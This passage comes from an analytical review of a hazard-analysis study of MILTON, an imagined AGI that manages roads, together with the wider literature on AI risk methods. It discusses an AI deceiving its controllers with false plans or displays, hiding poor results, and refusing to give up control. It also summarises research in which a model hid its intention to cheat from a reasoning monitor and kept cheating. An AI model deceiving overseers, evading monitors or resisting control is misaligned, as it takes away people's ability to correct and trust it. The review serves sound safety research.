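Their most distinctive recommendation concerns situation awareness (SA), the HFE term for knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In a large system, no single person or machine has all the information, so awareness is spread among them. The researchers argue that MILTON's controllers would need to know about both the roads and the information MILTON had, which would require access to its "mind", including its data, simulations and plans. They call this "explainable SA" and consider it a critical design requirement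 for AGI.

This follows from the rows on plans, imagination and awareness, and it would help with honest failures. If MILTON had closed a bridge because of a faulty sensor, its controllers could see what it believed and correct it. It would help much less if MILTON wanted to deceive them and produced the display they were reading. If MILTON sent a false plan on time, no link in the model would be broken. To guard against that, the controllers would need a way to see MILTON's reasoning without its cooperation, and McLean and colleagues do not explain how to build one.

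## How far the method and the forecast can be trusted

A list of 363 risks is more trustworthy if an analyst who repeated the exercise would produce much the same list, and if experts would agree with it. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL) on both points, along with two related methods, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) and Net-HARMS. Analysts use STPA to find unsafe commands in a model of who controls what. They use Net-HARMS to find risks in tasks, and then new risks that arise when those risks interact.

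Three groups of participants used the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability by comparing each participant's two analyses, and validity by comparing the analyses with an outside standard. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Neville Stanton, who co-invented EAST-BL, and Paul Salmon were among the five authors, and both had reason to hope for a better result.

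Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, had already reached the same verdict on Net-HARMS alone. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines four counts:

*MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))*

*H* is the number of hits (risks that both the analyst and the experts list), *M* the misses, *FA* the false alarms and *CR* the correct rejections (possible risks that both leave out). A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose experts consider 100 possible risks and judge 20 of them real. An analyst who finds 12 of the 20, misses eight and adds eight that the experts rejected would score .5. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) classes .2 as weak, .5 as moderate and .8 as strong, so an analyst with a moderate score could miss two in five of the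 risks that experts identify.

That 2023 study covers three methods for analysing accidents after the event, not EAST-BL, but its comparison of analysts' results matters for the road study. Thirty safety specialists analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian, then analysed it again four weeks later. The average scores were .47 to .49 when each analyst's second analysis was compared with the first. When the researchers compared ten of the analysts with one another, the scores for two of the three methods were only .31 and .34.

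Scott McLean broke all of MILTON's links himself, so another analyst might have produced a noticeably different list. Most of the 30 specialists had little experience of the methods they were using, whereas McLean worked alongside people who had developed his method. But the specialists only sorted and connected causes that the researchers gave them, while McLean had to think of each consequence, which leaves more room for two people to differ.

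In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode offer a partial defence. They compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with one that Dallat and Salmon had prepared. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their answers. Specialists who reviewed the false alarms thought some might be credible risks, so a low score can partly reflect gaps in Dallat and Salmon's analysis.

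The road study also involved several people, but they reviewed one list instead of pooling several: Salmon checked McLean's list, and the other six authors reviewed it. People who work separately identify risks that the others never considered, while reviewers mostly react to the list in front of them. However, pooling collects false alarms as well as hits.

Even a high validity score would show only that an analyst agreed with experts, not that the risks later caused harm. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2020), Salmon, Read and colleagues conceded that most of their field's methods for studying whole systems cannot simulate or predict behaviour, and that it was unclear whether many of them produced reliable or valid results. Four of the seven authors later published the road study, which has "forecasting" in its title. Its results are easier to defend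 as a list of things that could go wrong than as a forecast.

### Would STPA have found more?

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (2023), McCormack, Read and colleagues, including McLean and Salmon, compared four methods, among them EAST-BL and STPA, on an imaginary workplace. STPA performed best, with the highest hit rate and Matthews score and the second-lowest false alarm rate. However, a different analyst applied each method, so STPA may have performed best because its analyst was better.

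The *STPA Handbook* makes the bolder claim that STPA found every causal scenario that traditional techniques found, and many that they missed. Those comparisons were with fault trees and similar techniques, not with EAST-BL, and a method's own handbook is unlikely to be neutral about it.

STPA would have suited MILTON in one respect, because it starts from a model of who controls what and the team already had one for Australian roads. An STPA analyst would take a command, such as MILTON raising a speed limit, and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or give it too late. Raising the limit as fog forms is dangerous even if MILTON has all the weather information. EAST-BL would miss that risk because no link is broken. EAST-BL may do better than STPA with information that has little to do with commands, such as what the public hears about MILTON's costs.

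### The same team and a combat aircraft

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), with Carden as third author, applied EAST-BL to an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. It also used a second method, Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes, which breaks the items in an abstraction hierarchy, the kind of map the team had drawn for MILTON.

They found five main categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (people losing the ability to manage without AI). They thought existing defence design processes could handle most of the performance risks. But conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence. For every category except sub-optimal performance, they called for new controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system.

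The risks in both studies include ordinary operational failures and dangers specific to a very capable machine. The studies show that the team could apply EAST-BL to two very different systems, but the similar results don't independently confirm either set of risks, because the same eight people wrote both papers. They had also formed their view of the aircraft before publishing any EAST-BL results for it. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) used only the Broken Nodes method and concluded that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or that became too intelligent for people to manage.

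The studies also differ on goal alignment, which may be more informative. It is a main category for the aircraft, but the road study has no such category. The second method, which breaks items in an abstraction hierarchy, could explain this. The hierarchy includes a system's purposes, so breaking its items leads an analyst to ask about goals, while breaking links leads to questions about messages. The team had a hierarchy for MILTON and could have broken its items as well.

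### Objections to the design

McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the models or the risks, and that their analysis omits MILTON's connection to the internet and interactions between agents other than MILTON. EAST-BL, as the team used it, also doesn't rank risks and breaks only one link at a time. The paper's count of 546 social links doesn't fit the network it describes, and its category totals count some risks more than once.

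On outside validation, McLean and colleagues reply that members of the team developed EAST and EAST-BL and know road safety well. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody is developing an AGI road manager, so there are no experts on one to consult. The team's experience makes basic mistakes less likely, but the inventors of a method may find it hard to see what it misses. There are no experts on MILTON as a whole, but there are experts on its parts. Traffic controllers know what happens when a data feed fails, police know what their crash reports leave out, and AI researchers know how models respond to penalties. Ten outside specialists had already commented on the team's model of today's roads, and the team could have asked similar people to criticise MILTON.

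Without a ranking, a road agency that could afford five safeguards would have no way to choose among the road study's 363 rows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the road study provides neither. Leaving out probability is fair, because any figure for a machine that might exist in 2050 would be close to guesswork.

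Severity would be easier to judge. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, and a "strict" loss is permanent, such as human extinction. The 21 risks of MILTON leaving human control could be rated on this scale. Concealing a plan to close one street would probably be a deviation, while refusing to give up control of every autonomous car in the state would be at least a bounded loss.

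Breaking one link at a time is a limitation in a study of emergent risk. McLean and colleagues do examine the connections between parts of the system, which a component-by-component check would miss. But Hulme and colleagues define emergent risks as new risks created when risks across a system interact, and one broken link can't show two failures interacting. If MILTON stopped receiving crash data, for example, drivers' complaints might still alert it to a dangerous junction, unless those stopped arriving in the same week. Two broken links that look minor in separate rows could then create a serious danger together.

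Stanton and Harvey left combined failures to later work, and the number of possible combinations helps explain why. MILTON's 31 social links make 465 pairs, even before counting the items of information each link should carry. Analysts could reduce the work by looking only at links that might fail together, such as those that depend on the same mobile network. They could also use Net-HARMS, which Salmon helped to develop and which deals with interacting risks, although it did no better than EAST-BL in the tests.

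McLean and colleagues recognise that an AGI connected to the internet could suffer cyberattacks or make harmful use of what it found there. They set these risks aside because they were studying the effects of missing information, not how information travels. That reason holds for an attacker who blocks a message, since the result is the same as any other broken link, but not for one who changes a message. If traffic status never reaches a car, the driver may get stuck in a jam, but if an attacker reports that a flooded road is clear, thousands of cars may drive into the water. Leaving out the internet is also hard to reconcile with the envisioned world, in which MILTON communicates through apps and social media.

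Given these gaps, "subset" describes the analysis better than "comprehensive". McLean and colleagues use both words, calling the list a subset just before they call the analysis comprehensive in their conclusion.

### What has happened since

The paper's abstract describes AGI as "imminent", but the dates it relies on are 2040 to 2070, from work published in 2011 and 2016. Some newer forecasts put AGI much sooner. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a report from SCSP, an American policy institute, mentions experts who thought AGI could arrive within two to three years, or by 2027 or 2028. This evidence is second-hand and refers only to "some experts", so it can't replace a new survey.

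If AGI arrived in the 2030s, roads would probably have fewer autonomous cars than the team imagined for 2050, so MILTON would depend more on human drivers. A government would still have to decide to hand over its roads, which might take many more years. An early arrival matters more for the controls, because McLean and colleagues leave most of the work on them to later research, and researchers may have less time to do it.

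There is also early evidence from real AI systems on what overseers can see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model monitored the reasoning it wrote out on the way to an answer. When they penalised the first model for reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. They advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

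This resembles the road study's rows on explanations and behaviour, in which MILTON's controllers can't tell what it is doing or why. It also lends some support to the argument that MILTON might conceal poor results to avoid punishment, because a penalty reduced disclosure. But a penalty can do this without any plan to deceive, since training favours whatever avoids the penalty. The model was also not an AGI running a road system, so the experiment makes a few of the 363 risks more believable but doesn't show how likely the others are.

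The OpenAI experiment also shows a weakness in the method. The model's reasoning still reached the monitor, so no link was broken, but the reasoning left out the information the monitor most needed. The same could happen to the "explainable SA" that McLean and colleagues recommend. If controllers penalised MILTON for the plans it showed them, they might train it to show them less.

A failure on the roads could be just as hard to classify. For example, several driverless taxis might enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction.

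An EAST-BL analyst might record this as information about road conditions that failed to reach the cars. But the cars might have detected the closure and responded badly, in which case no link was broken. An investigator would need to know what the cars had detected before deciding whether to improve the warnings or the driving software.

### Hazard analysis for today's AI

People who manage the risks of advanced AI have made only limited use of methods like these. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from other safety-critical industries and selected ten for companies trying to build AGI. The ten included STPA, with the mildest of three levels of recommendation, but not EAST-BL. They excluded techniques for ensuring that people perform routine tasks reliably, a traditional concern of human factors, but noted that these might become more relevant.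 They also advised companies to use several techniques.

The position had not changed much by February 2026. Ziosi and colleagues write that the application of risk management, system safety engineering and hazard analysis to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) "remains comparatively limited", though they describe some recent exceptions, including work that adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. They add that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and address narrow systems.

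The first stage of risk management that they describe includes defining a system's purpose, boundaries, surroundings and likely users, which is roughly what the team did for MILTON in the road study. A road agency that wants to use a model has to do this work, even though a developer who tests the model on its own can skip much of it.

Stix and colleagues come closer to the question EAST-BL is meant to answer. They advise decision-makers to check whether a failure could spread across connected AI and non-AI systems, especially in high-stakes settings such as critical national infrastructure. They suggest using threat modelling, which works out how harm could come about, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They also argue that an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved the alignment problem. This supports McLean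 and colleagues' focus on missing data, which a hazard analysis limited to hostile machines would overlook.

Human factors researchers could contribute here, but they have also had trouble getting their methods to practitioners in other fields. In their 2020 review, Salmon and colleagues describe many of the methods as new, difficult and time-consuming to apply. Salmon thought practitioners struggled to keep up with them and stayed with the methods they already knew. Stanton disagreed that there was a gap between research and practice. He pointed to his work with car makers and safety organisations, where he had taught accident investigators two of the methods within a day.
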